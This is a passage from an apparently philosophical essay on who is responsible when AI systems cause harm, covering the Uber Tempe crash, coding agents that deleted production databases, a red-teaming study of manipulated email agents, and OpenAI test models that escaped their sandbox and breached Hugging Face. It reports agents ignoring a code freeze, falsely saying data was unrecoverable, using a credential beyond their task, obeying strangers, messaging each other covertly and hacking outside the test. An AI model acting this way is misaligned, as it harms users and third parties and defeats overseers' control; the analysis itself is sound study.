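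On the strict view of AI as a tool, Vasquez and McGee answer for what their cars did because they were using them. Both were culpable, but it is a mistake to stop there, because treating Vasquez's fault as the whole explanation leaves no reason to ask why the car was set to wait a second before braking, or why she was alone in it. We can think her sentence was fair and still think people blamed her too much, by treating her failure as an excuse for everyone else's.

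The tool view also treats the two drivers as more alike than they were. McGee chose to use Autopilot in his car on that road. Vasquez switched the software on, but Uber had developed it, put it into service and chosen the route, and was paying her to sit at the wheel. It seems odd to call her the user and Uber only the maker of her tool.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that harms from AI produce an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. On this account, Vasquez was one of many responsible people. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which is close to accountability. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm, even if she isn't at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

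Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents again. He owes them an explanation, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason to do something remains after we fail to do it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't manage it has reason to take them tomorrow. Similarly, a driver who has failed to keep a child safe should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

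Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol's software misclassifies a gap in the fog as a clear road and speeds the car up. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, as are testers, regulators and others who contributed even slightly.

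The Tempe case is similar but involves more people. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching or if Uber had found a way to keep Volvo's automatic braking on, and quite possibly if a second person had been in the car. Each of these failures passes the but-for test. This would count as diffusion in the formal work on committees.

Kiener's account also helps interpret the Benavides verdict. He rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it, since having an accomplice doesn't excuse anyone. The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because the jury was dividing a sum of money, so they don't mean that McGee deserved only two-thirds of the blame he would have deserved in an ordinary car.

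Kiener thinks abundance creates a dilemma, because we can't in practice hold everyone answerable, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. The first problem seems exaggerated for Tempe. Within two years the NTSB had obtained the company's data, interviewed its staff and published a detailed explanation. It may have helped that the agency doesn't assign blame and that US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. But the company gave its answers to an agency, which isn't the same as giving them to Herzberg's family.

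The second half is closer to what happened. Vasquez had broken a clear rule, so singling her out wasn't arbitrary, but her violation doesn't justify leaving out the people who had stopped checking whether drivers obeyed the rule.

As with Tigard's flexible process, a gap in blame could remain even if a hundred people owed the family an explanation. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal that somebody was at fault. The answers in Tempe did reveal fault. For a crash in which everyone had taken proper care, his reply amounts to saying that no blame is missing. That may well be right, but someone who believes in responsibility gaps would want an argument for it.

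### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either nobody is to blame for a harm because it was an accident, or somebody is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. In *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare someone who is indirectly to blame to a drunk person who can no longer control what he does but could have stopped drinking earlier. The comparison fits the people at Uber who made their decisions months before the crash. It also fits Vasquez, who could do almost nothing by the time she looked up but was at fault for having started the show.

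They think the real problem is a control gap, a mismatch between what a machine can bring about and how well it responds to moral reasons. A person with moral control can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may not be able to recognise them, but it should at least behave as if it did, closely enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Uber's car had a wide control gap. It could move its two tonnes at 45 mph through places where people walk, but when it couldn't identify a moving object, it treated the object as stationary. The car didn't need to identify Herzberg to brake for her. A careful human driver who sees a shape in the road and can't tell whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian slows down, because it is wrong to hit either.

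The main advantage of this approach is that one can find a control gap before anybody dies. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car. Anyone looking only at past harms would have seen little wrong with the software, although it already ignored an object's history whenever it reclassified the object.

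The claim that there are no responsibility gaps is harder to accept in full. Someone can plainly be blamed for the death in Tempe. But a gap can also be a matter of degree, as in the ferry disaster of 1987, and Tempe may have a gap of this kind. Uber switched off Volvo's braking for a technical reason, added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and justified removing the second person by pointing to a new tablet. Each decision may have been only somewhat careless, and different people may have made them, so their blame could fall short of what the death seems to call for. Closing the control gap would have saved Herzberg, but that doesn't settle how much any one of these people was to blame.

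### Meaningful human control

One way to close such a gap is meaningful human control, which for Santoni de Sio and Mecacci means designing systems that fit the relevant human reasons and capacities. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The tracing condition requires that we can trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands its abilities and knows she may have to answer for what it does.

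The car failed the tracking condition. People at Uber presumably wanted it not to hit anyone and not to brake violently for things that weren't there. In an emergency, the software served the second aim at the expense of the first. To meet the condition, the software would have needed to remember where an object had been, allow for people who cross away from crosswalks, and brake even when it could only soften the impact. Uber made all these changes before it resumed testing nine months later. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

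This is partly hindsight, because Uber's engineers now knew which accident to prevent. They were also testing at no more than 25 mph, and found that removing the one-second delay caused no extra false alarms at those speeds. Removing it might have caused some at 45 mph, but Uber could have driven more slowly.

Vasquez appeared to meet the tracing condition. She had at least three weeks of training, which covered the software's limitations, and she knew that her job was to intervene. But control also has to fit human capacities, and people are bad at watching for rare failures. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact leaves no one time to react. Meaningful control in Tempe would have needed a second person in the car, shorter shifts at the wheel and a camera that detected when the driver looked away. Uber later introduced these as well. The new camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks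 away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

A company that puts someone in the driver's seat without such support gets a person to blame but little safety. Blaming an inattentive driver is fairer when she has had that support, because it gives her a real chance to do the job.

The idea does not require the person in control to be the user. Companies now carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. A passenger who asks such a car to take her to the airport is its user, because she has given it its task, but she can't brake and has no duty to watch the road. If the car kills a pedestrian on the way, anyone who holds a strict tool view has to blame her or admit that no user is responsible. Blaming her would be absurd. Yet the car could run the same software, with the same mistakes, as a test car with a safety driver, and the company would be no less at fault for those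 mistakes because it had put an employee in the test car's front seat.

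## The coding agent that deletes its user's database

In two incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live database without anyone asking it to, and in one of them the user had told it to change nothing. This happened even though the user of a coding agent, unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, can give it orders while it works, read what it writes and switch it off. Because users have this control, the view of AI as a tool should fit coding agents if it fits any learning machine.

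### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent had made changes he hadn't requested, overwritten code and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*. He declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the code, and told the agent to change nothing more without explicit permission. SaaStr counts eleven such warnings in capital letters.

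On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent ran destructive commands in response to database queries that came back empty. It could reach the live records because Replit used a single database for both testing and real data, which SaaStr says it never expected. Replit also had no setting that enforced a freeze, and no way to discuss plans with the agent without letting it edit the code.

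The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. This was false, and he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function, according to The Stack (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents (TechTarget).

Lemkin wrote on X that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and asked how anyone could use it on a live system if it ignored all orders. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV (2025) reported, and Replit began to separate test databases from live ones. In its account, SaaStr only briefly raises the question of its own fault, over its assumption about the databases. The press reports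 include no comment from the developer of the model the agent ran on.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

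The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete data. The agent sent one command, Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The volume also held the backups that PocketOS relied on.

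The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving at their counters. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data within a few days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

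When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a model will produce plausible reasons on request whether or not they were the real causes. The rules were also poorly suited to preventing the deletion. One told the agent never to guess, which is hard to follow consistently. The other banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent didn't use git to delete the volume. Replit's agent, by contrast, broke an order that plainly covered what it did.

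Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that didn't work, and he blamed Railway even more. He left the model's responsibility for a later post. When a critic complained that he was blaming everyone except PocketOS, he replied "We owned our mistake", meaning that the company had kept a key to the live system on one of its computers (PC Gamer's *Here we go again*). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

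Crane said that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the easiest choice gave more access than the job required. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab describes control which projects a token can reach, not what it can do there, except in a system for outside apps. A narrower token for changing the live service's web addresses might still have been able to delete its data.

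### Collaborators or instruments

Andreessen defended the tool view by denying that AI wants anything. Some philosophers defend it better by accepting that these machines are agents and arguing that people are still responsible for what the machines do.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, starts with simple agents, which pursue a goal in response to their surroundings. Some agents also follow rules, and some do so under an authority that can stop them or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots follow rules under supervision but are not responsible agents.

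Nyholm argues that such machines collaborate with people instead of acting independently, because people set their goals. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent tells her to rake the leaves and supervises, they are acting together, even if she does most of the raking. When an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, the adult is responsible, although the child holds the gun. He therefore thinks we should worry less about responsibility gaps and more about which of the people involved is most responsible. He suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too.

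In the Replit case, these questions point to different parties. Lemkin set the goals and supervised the work, but Replit alone controlled what the agent could access. The agent followed Lemkin's preferences on most things but not on the freeze. He could have stopped using it, but he learned of the deletion only afterwards. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to intervene.

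Nyholm accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of machines and couldn't stop them, but he treats this as a different problem from the one raised by machines we ordinarily use. The two incidents make that distinction harder to draw, because Lemkin and Crane were in charge of their agents before and after the deletions but had no effective control during the short time the deletions took.

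Nyholm also admits that his approach is hardest to apply when the people involved aren't clearly working together. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that worries about gaps are still justified in such cases. PocketOS is an example. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the storage, but they had no common plan for this job, and Railway's system treated the command like any other program's.

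Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees with Nyholm that the machines are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with us. On one leading theory, two people who go for a walk together each intend that the two of them go for a walk, fit their plans to each other's, and know that they both do this. A self-driving car doesn't have to intend that it and its passenger make the trip together. It only has to drive, and the passenger uses it to get home. Köhler concludes that the car is an instrument even if, like a horse or a police dog, it is also an agent.

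We already have norms for using animals in this way. People who train and sell attack dogs must train them well, make sure users can control them, and explain the risks. Users must keep the dogs from hurting bystanders. Köhler thinks the norms for AI should be stricter, because designers and users have more control over an AI system than over a dog. Using a dangerous machine that nobody can predict is reckless. If the risk was low and everybody took proper care, any harm was an accident, and it is right that nobody is responsible.

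### An instrument that disobeys

An agent that breaks an explicit order is still its user's instrument in one sense. Lemkin was still using Replit's agent to build an app on the day it deleted his database. In another sense, an instrument is what someone uses to do a particular thing, as a burglar uses a hammer to break a window. The agent was not Lemkin's instrument for deleting the database, because the deletion broke his orders and served none of his purposes.

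Köhler can accept this, because on his account responsibility depends on whether designers and users took enough care, and the harm need not be something the user did through the machine. But this gives up much of the original tool view. The traditional rule made the operator responsible for whatever a working machine did. On his account, users and designers are responsible if they took unreasonable risks, and sometimes nobody is responsible. He can call a disobedient agent an instrument only because the word no longer implies that a user must answer for the harm.

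The order still matters to blame, because it was a precaution. Whether it excuses Lemkin depends on whether he could reasonably rely on it. The first warning was sensible, but by the eleventh he had good evidence that warnings didn't work, and he should have expected the agent to break the freeze. By SaaStr's account, though, he didn't know that the agent could reach the live records. If it had been working on a separate copy, as he assumed, he would have lost some time and a test version when it ignored him. Replit knew how it had arranged its databases, so it could better foresee the damage a broken freeze might do.

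Suppose Lemkin had instead given the order to a new employee, who deleted the database anyway. We would mainly blame the employee, who understood the order and had no excuse for not asking permission. Lemkin might owe an explanation, and perhaps compensation, to the people whose records he had lost. But he wouldn't be to blame for the deletion merely for hiring someone who turned out to be disobedient.

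If it was equally reasonable to rely on the agent, the order excuses Lemkin just as much. But the agent, unlike the employee, probably can't take the blame that Lemkin avoids. Both agents wrote the kind of thing an ashamed employee might write, and Cursor's even explained that it should have asked first. These messages are poor evidence that either agent understood the criticism, even though they look a little like the response to criticism that Nyholm requires of a responsible agent. Either agent would probably have written something similar if Lemkin or Crane had wrongly accused it.

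A defender of the tool view might say that giving an agent an order is more like pressing a brake pedal than like instructing an employee. If a driver presses the brake and the car speeds up, we blame the manufacturer. This comparison fits Replit fairly well, and Masad's apology and refund were what one would expect from a company whose product had failed. It fits PocketOS less well, because nobody there had given an order that clearly ruled out the deletion. A brake also has only one function, whereas an agent, as Abdelwahab points out, works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift away from what the user meant.

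### Blame for giving too much access

Nobody at PocketOS chose to delete the data, but people made choices that allowed the agent to delete it. We can blame someone for giving an agent too much access even if nobody is to blame for what it then did. When a human employee does the damage, it is easy to overlook the people who made it possible. If a clerk takes a master key from a colleague's drawer and throws out the contents of the wrong storeroom, we blame the clerk, and may forget to ask why the key was in the drawer or why it opened every room.

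At PocketOS, several people or companies could share the blame for access:

- PocketOS kept the token in a file the agent could read. Crane says that he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do, which is a partial excuse, since Railway admits that it didn't make this obvious.
- Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but carried out the same deletion at once when a program asked for it. It therefore knew that people delete things by mistake and had a remedy, which it extended to programs only after this incident. According to Crane, it was also encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service.
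- Cursor had publicly acknowledged a critical bug four months earlier, Crane reports, after an agent went on running commands although its user had told it to run nothing.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. It would depend on how often the model made such guesses, and on what Anthropic knew and told companies like Cursor about this. The published accounts don't establish any of these facts.

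It is unclear which company was the user and which was the deployer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists PocketOS as the deployer, presumably because it put the agent to work on its own systems. Cursor also fits that description, since it supplied the agent and some of its standing rules. If blame depended on who was the user or the deployer, it would therefore depend on which label we chose for each company.

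Crane compared PocketOS to a driver who crashes and finds that his car has none of the airbags he paid for, and asked whether that was the driver's fault (PC Gamer). The comparison better supports dividing the blame than clearing PocketOS of it. The manufacturer is responsible for the injuries that airbags would have prevented, while the driver may still be responsible for the crash. Similarly, PocketOS can be at fault for exposing the token and Railway for making the deletion so hard to undo.

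Blame also depends less on the size of the loss than one might expect. Railway had separate copies of the data for disasters such as fires. If those copies had been unusable, PocketOS might have lost three months of its customers' data for good, and many more people would have felt that somebody had to answer for it, even though nobody would have been more careless. The strength of that feeling is therefore not very reliable evidence that blame is missing, which is a problem for Da Silva's definition of a gap.

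Crane did accept a duty to the rental firms, who had paid PocketOS and had no dealings with Cursor. The strict tool view is most defensible on this point, because someone who uses an agent to serve other people shouldn't send them to the software company for an explanation, even if that company was more at fault.

### When the person who asks is not the owner

Lemkin and Crane both owned the data that their agents deleted. An agent that also answers strangers can harm its owner at someone else's request. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents could use email and a chat service and could run any command on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Other people could write to it but had no authority over it.

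Three of the cases separate the person who asked from the person who was harmed:

| Who asked | For what | What the agent did | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natalie, not the owner | to delete an email containing a secret | wiped its own email setup | Chris, the owner, who had to reinstall it |
| Aditya, not the owner | a list of recent emails, then their contents | sent 124 records and the text of nine emails unrelated to him | the owner and the people who had written the emails |
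| Aditya, under a false pretext | emails from the mailbox of an invented owner | sent them with bank details and a Social Security number | nobody, since the researchers had planted the data |

In Natalie's case, the agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting the whole account, which it called the nuclear option. Crane wants systems to require confirmation before they destroy anything. This agent did ask for confirmation, but it asked Natalie, who was the wrong person, and she approved. The reset didn't delete the email, which was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

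Aditya asked for the emails under a false pretext. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the person who requested the data or with whoever created the agent without enough safeguards, and they leave the question open. If the data had been real, a natural answer would be that both were responsible, for different things. A stranger who tricks an agent into handing over bank details has misused it, and the owner may be careless for letting an agent with access to private email take requests from strangers.

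On the strict tool view, both the requester, who gave the agent its task, and the owner, who set it running, could count as the user. This problem rarely arises with a hammer, because the person who picks it up decides what to hit. Natalie's case is the least clear. She wanted her secret gone and probably didn't want to hurt Chris, but the agent had warned her that the step was drastic. Outside an experiment, she would seem more to blame than Chris, who hadn't asked for the reset.

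The researchers gave the agents very broad permissions and set out to find failures, so the study shows that such things can happen but not how often they do.

### An owner nobody can identify

The day after the reset, Chris told his agent to summarise what had happened and post about it, and it published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Chris's agent on an "arrests" list, accusing it of stealing Natalie's password. The accusation was false, since the password was fictional and Natalie had shared it herself. Shapira and colleagues don't name the owner of the accusing agent, and its post no longer exists.

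That doesn't show that tracing the owner was impossible, and the accusation seems to have done little damage. But a similar post about a person could get them fired, and they might know only the name of the account that posted it. About 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook in its first weeks. Shapira and colleagues point out that a displayed name doesn't show who has authority over an agent.

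An owner who carelessly lets an agent publish accusations is to blame even if nobody finds out who the owner is, just as a careless driver who hits a cyclist and drives off is to blame even if the police never find him. The owner's anonymity doesn't by itself create a gap in culpability, but it leaves the victim with no explanation and nobody to sue.

A court might still compensate the victim by seizing the agent's funds, as Leibo and colleagues propose for agents that outlive their owners, but most agents have no money of their own. Linking each agent to a person who can be reached would be a more general remedy. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme on AI agents that has agent identity as one of its priorities.

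## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Their owner was quickly identified, unlike the owner of the agent that posted a false accusation on Moltbook. OpenAI had designed and trained the models, and its own staff gave them their task, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user.

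This case should fit the view of AI as a tool, because the rule Matthias described holds either the operator or the manufacturer responsible, and OpenAI was both. But a company is a large group of people, and it is much harder to say which of them, if any, did something wrong. Other companies face the same question. Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

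### What the staff set up and intended

OpenAI staff were running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They wanted to measure the models' full capabilities so that the company could choose suitable safeguards before releasing a model. They therefore ran the models without the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous hacking, and relied instead on an isolated environment with no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release.

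The staff therefore did ask the models to hack, but only practice targets. If the only intent comes from the prompt, as one person told Newton, the intent was OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not intend the models to enter Hugging Face. Similarly, an officer who orders her gunners to shell a firing range hasn't ordered them to shell the village next to it, even if the shells land there.

Both companies agree that OpenAI meant no harm. In its later technical report, OpenAI called the models' actions an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When CBS News (2026) asked him in August whether the breach was a crime, he began by saying that it had felt "very weird and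 unprecedented". His view that there was no malice carries some weight because he had more reason than most people to be angry, but people can be badly at fault without malice.

It is less clear how to judge the models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they hadn't explicitly been hacking into Hugging Face and were just completing a task. In August, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its findings from examining the agents' written reasoning. Some agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", according to a lawsuit quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and none tried to tell a human. Such reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model understood, but it is better than the apology Crane got from his coding agent, because the agents wrote it while they were acting and not in answer to an accusation. It is not evidence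 of what the staff intended. No person wanted this break-in, so it was a misaligned action and not misuse.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report and The Record's account supply most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at the two companies learned or decided |
|---|---|
| about 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of agents using the internet against the rules |
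| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff, who trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI's responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown party's AI agent attacked it, and that it has told law enforcement |
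| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI's staff back to the hacking test |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen login details and realise that they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July, then, OpenAI was worried that it might be one of the victims.

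OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has since sued the company, alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's alerts did point its staff to trouble inside the company's own network. But they apparently didn't know the agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported. They didn't find evidence that their own models were involved until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

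### The staff who ran the test

The people who set up the test had a good deal of control. They could have postponed it or put more barriers between the models and the internet. They also knew the models were good at hacking, since the purpose of the test was to measure how good.

The testers' best excuse is that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. This excuse is weaker here than it would be in most tests, because ExploitGym measures whether a model can discover flaws. An environment that is secure only until a model discovers one is a poor place to run it. Nobody could have named the flaw in advance, but the testers could have foreseen that the models might find a way out, which was reason enough to have a second barrier and someone keeping watch.

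Some security researchers thought the cause was simply human error in setting up the test environment, which may not have been properly isolated (TechSpot). If they are right, the staff have even less of an excuse.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave off filters that would have stopped the models from hacking, because they would have spoiled a test of how well the models could hack. That was a much weaker reason for not watching the models closely, since a monitor that only alerted someone would have interfered much less with the test. OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses in its released products would have recognised the incident as unsafe.

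Whoever started a particular run was not necessarily at fault, since that person may have chosen none of these settings. An engineer who starts an approved test in an approved environment is following the employer's procedure, as Uber's safety driver would have been if she really had been using the tablet.

The people who trained the models had a different kind of control. Like the manufacturer of Matthias's elevator, they chose what earned a good score. Axios reported that models in training sometimes received a reward after reaching an answer by a method nobody intended. OpenAI also trained the research prototype during the weeks when agents had unintended access to the internet. The trainers didn't choose the break-in, but a model that earns a reward for going round an obstacle will probably go round others. How much they should have known depends on whether anybody was checking how the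 models got their answers.

### The staff who saw the warnings

The staff on call on 27 June are easy to blame in hindsight. They found that agents were messaging one another and using the messaging system to move through the network. They could at least have advised the company to stop the test, but they advised that this wasn't necessary.

But an alert from a hacking test is bound to look like hacking, so staff who traced one to the test had some reason to relax. The operator of the Therac-25 had similarly become used to error messages that turned out to be harmless. The staff's mistake, a real but fairly ordinary one, was perhaps that they asked where the activity came from but not whether it had gone further than the test allowed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

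The advice of 27 June also may not have caused the break-in under the but-for test, since the break-in might have happened without it. If the on-call staff had stopped the test that day, the company would probably have investigated, closed the routes that the agents had used and started again. It did this the following week, and the agents then found another way out.

The decision to resume on 7 July almost certainly did. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of one of its own systems. Its staff had shut the system down, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported a flaw to the software's developer. These steps dealt with particular faults, but the evidence suggested a more general problem, which was that the models would look for a way out whenever it helped with their task. Whoever approved the restart had more control and more knowledge than the staff on call in June.

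### The leadership

OpenAI's leaders had plenty of control, since they could have kept the tests switched off. Their excuse is that, according to the technical report, the agents' messages and what they meant "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response in early July. But on-call staff had come across the same messages on 27 June, and the information evidently didn't reach the leaders who needed it.

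Ignorance is a good excuse only if it isn't one's own fault. If the leaders had told staff to report anything of this kind and someone failed to do so, most of the blame falls on that person. If the leaders had never set up a reliable way to report it, they are at fault for not knowing. This would be what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap, in which people fail to see a duty they have.

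Bonta, the California Attorney General, takes the harsher view in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. He attributes the break-in to a culture that put growth and speed before safety, and alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own policies. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if the figure is correct, it makes the July break-in harder to treat as a freak event and would move attention from the on-call staff to the people who decided how OpenAI ran its tests. How much it does so depends on how many of the cases came before July and how serious they were, since losing control of an agent could mean anything from a forbidden download to an attack on another company.

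### The company as an agent

We can also ask whether OpenAI itself was to blame, separately from any of its staff. Pettit, who described the discursive dilemma, argues that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. On his account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can form a judgement about them, and has enough control to act on that judgement. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, for example by collecting reports, weighing them at a meeting and stopping a project.

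OpenAI seems to meet these conditions. It faced a choice on 7 July, had the means to judge the risk, and could keep the tests off. Most importantly, the company may have known more than any one of its members. One team had seen the unauthorised use of the internet in May, the on-call staff had seen the messages in June, and the responders had seen the takeover in July. Together, these observations were a rather clear warning, though perhaps nobody had combined them.

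American courts have sometimes reasoned this way. In a 1987 case about unreported cash transactions, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the Bank of New England as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. This reasoning is open to abuse, because in a large enough company somebody knows nearly everything. It is fairer as a standard for what the company should have known, since we expect a company that runs dangerous tests to bring its warnings together.

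It can make sense to blame OpenAI even though a company has no feelings, because the people inside it can understand a criticism, feel ashamed of what they did together and change how they work, whereas a model has nobody inside it to do this. Sparrow doubted that we could punish a robot because it can't suffer, and that may rule out blaming the aircraft without ruling out blaming OpenAI.

Blaming the company can become a way of blaming nobody. Investors largely bear the cost of a fine, and the people who made the decisions may have changed jobs by the time it is imposed. If no individual did anything bad enough to deserve punishment, those who want to see someone punished will be disappointed, a problem philosophers call the retribution gap. Da Silva's definition, however, is based on how much responsibility we can attribute to any person or group. If OpenAI as a group was at fault, its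 share could make up the difference between the small failings of its staff and the blame the break-in seems to warrant.

### Hacking without a hacker

Hacking laws fit this case badly because lawmakers wrote them for people who break in on purpose. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Some of its provisions cover people who cause damage recklessly, or even by accident, but only if they meant to get in. California's statute applies to someone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to access it.

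If a person had done what the agents did, proving intent would be simple. The agents aimed at Hugging Face's data, and some evidence suggests they recognised that they weren't allowed to have it, but a court can't convict a model. It could convict the staff, but they didn't aim at Hugging Face and didn't know that the agents were there.

A prosecutor might try to combine the two by treating the agents' knowledge as the company's. The law does something like this with employees, so a company can be guilty because of what its salesman knew. But treating a model as an employee would be a large step, and an odd one for anyone who thinks AI is only a tool, because a tool has no knowledge to attribute to its owner.

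Another route is wilful blindness, which courts accept as a substitute for knowledge. In American law, this usually means that someone believed a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A man who agrees to carry a locked suitcase across a border for a large sum, and takes care not to ask what is in it, is wilfully blind. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert and found its source, so they did not avoid finding out. They seem to have misjudged what they saw, which is not wilful blindness. The argument would be stronger if a leader had told staff not to send such reports upwards, but nothing published so far shows this.

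Negligence fits much better. A person is negligent if she fails to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, whatever she intended. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea in a formula in 1947. Someone is negligent if she leaves out a precaution and

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the tests off until OpenAI had built a stronger environment would have cost $1 million, and that a break-in would cost other people $20 million. If the stronger environment would have prevented the break-in, it was negligent to resume when the chance of one was above 5%. In early May, a sensible person might have put the chance well below that. It is hard to see how anyone could have been confident of it on 7 July, two days after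 the company found that agents had taken over one of its own systems.

We can't work out from the formula what the probability was, and people tend to guess too low for kinds of events they have never seen. Intent is irrelevant to the formula, which includes neither the staff's good motives nor whether the models wanted anything.

Recklessness lies between the two. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway, so much would depend on what the people who approved the restart were thinking. Quiggin calls the conduct of AI companies reckless negligence, which conflates recklessness with negligence. If OpenAI's staff believed they had fixed the problem, they were at most negligent.

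Negligence describes the incident better than hacking does, but it may not be more useful in court. Uber's safety driver was originally charged with negligent homicide, but the federal hacking statute has no equivalent offence for carelessness. In a civil case, Hugging Face would have to prove its loss, and American courts are often reluctant to make a careless company pay strangers for purely financial harm.

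### Whether anyone was culpable

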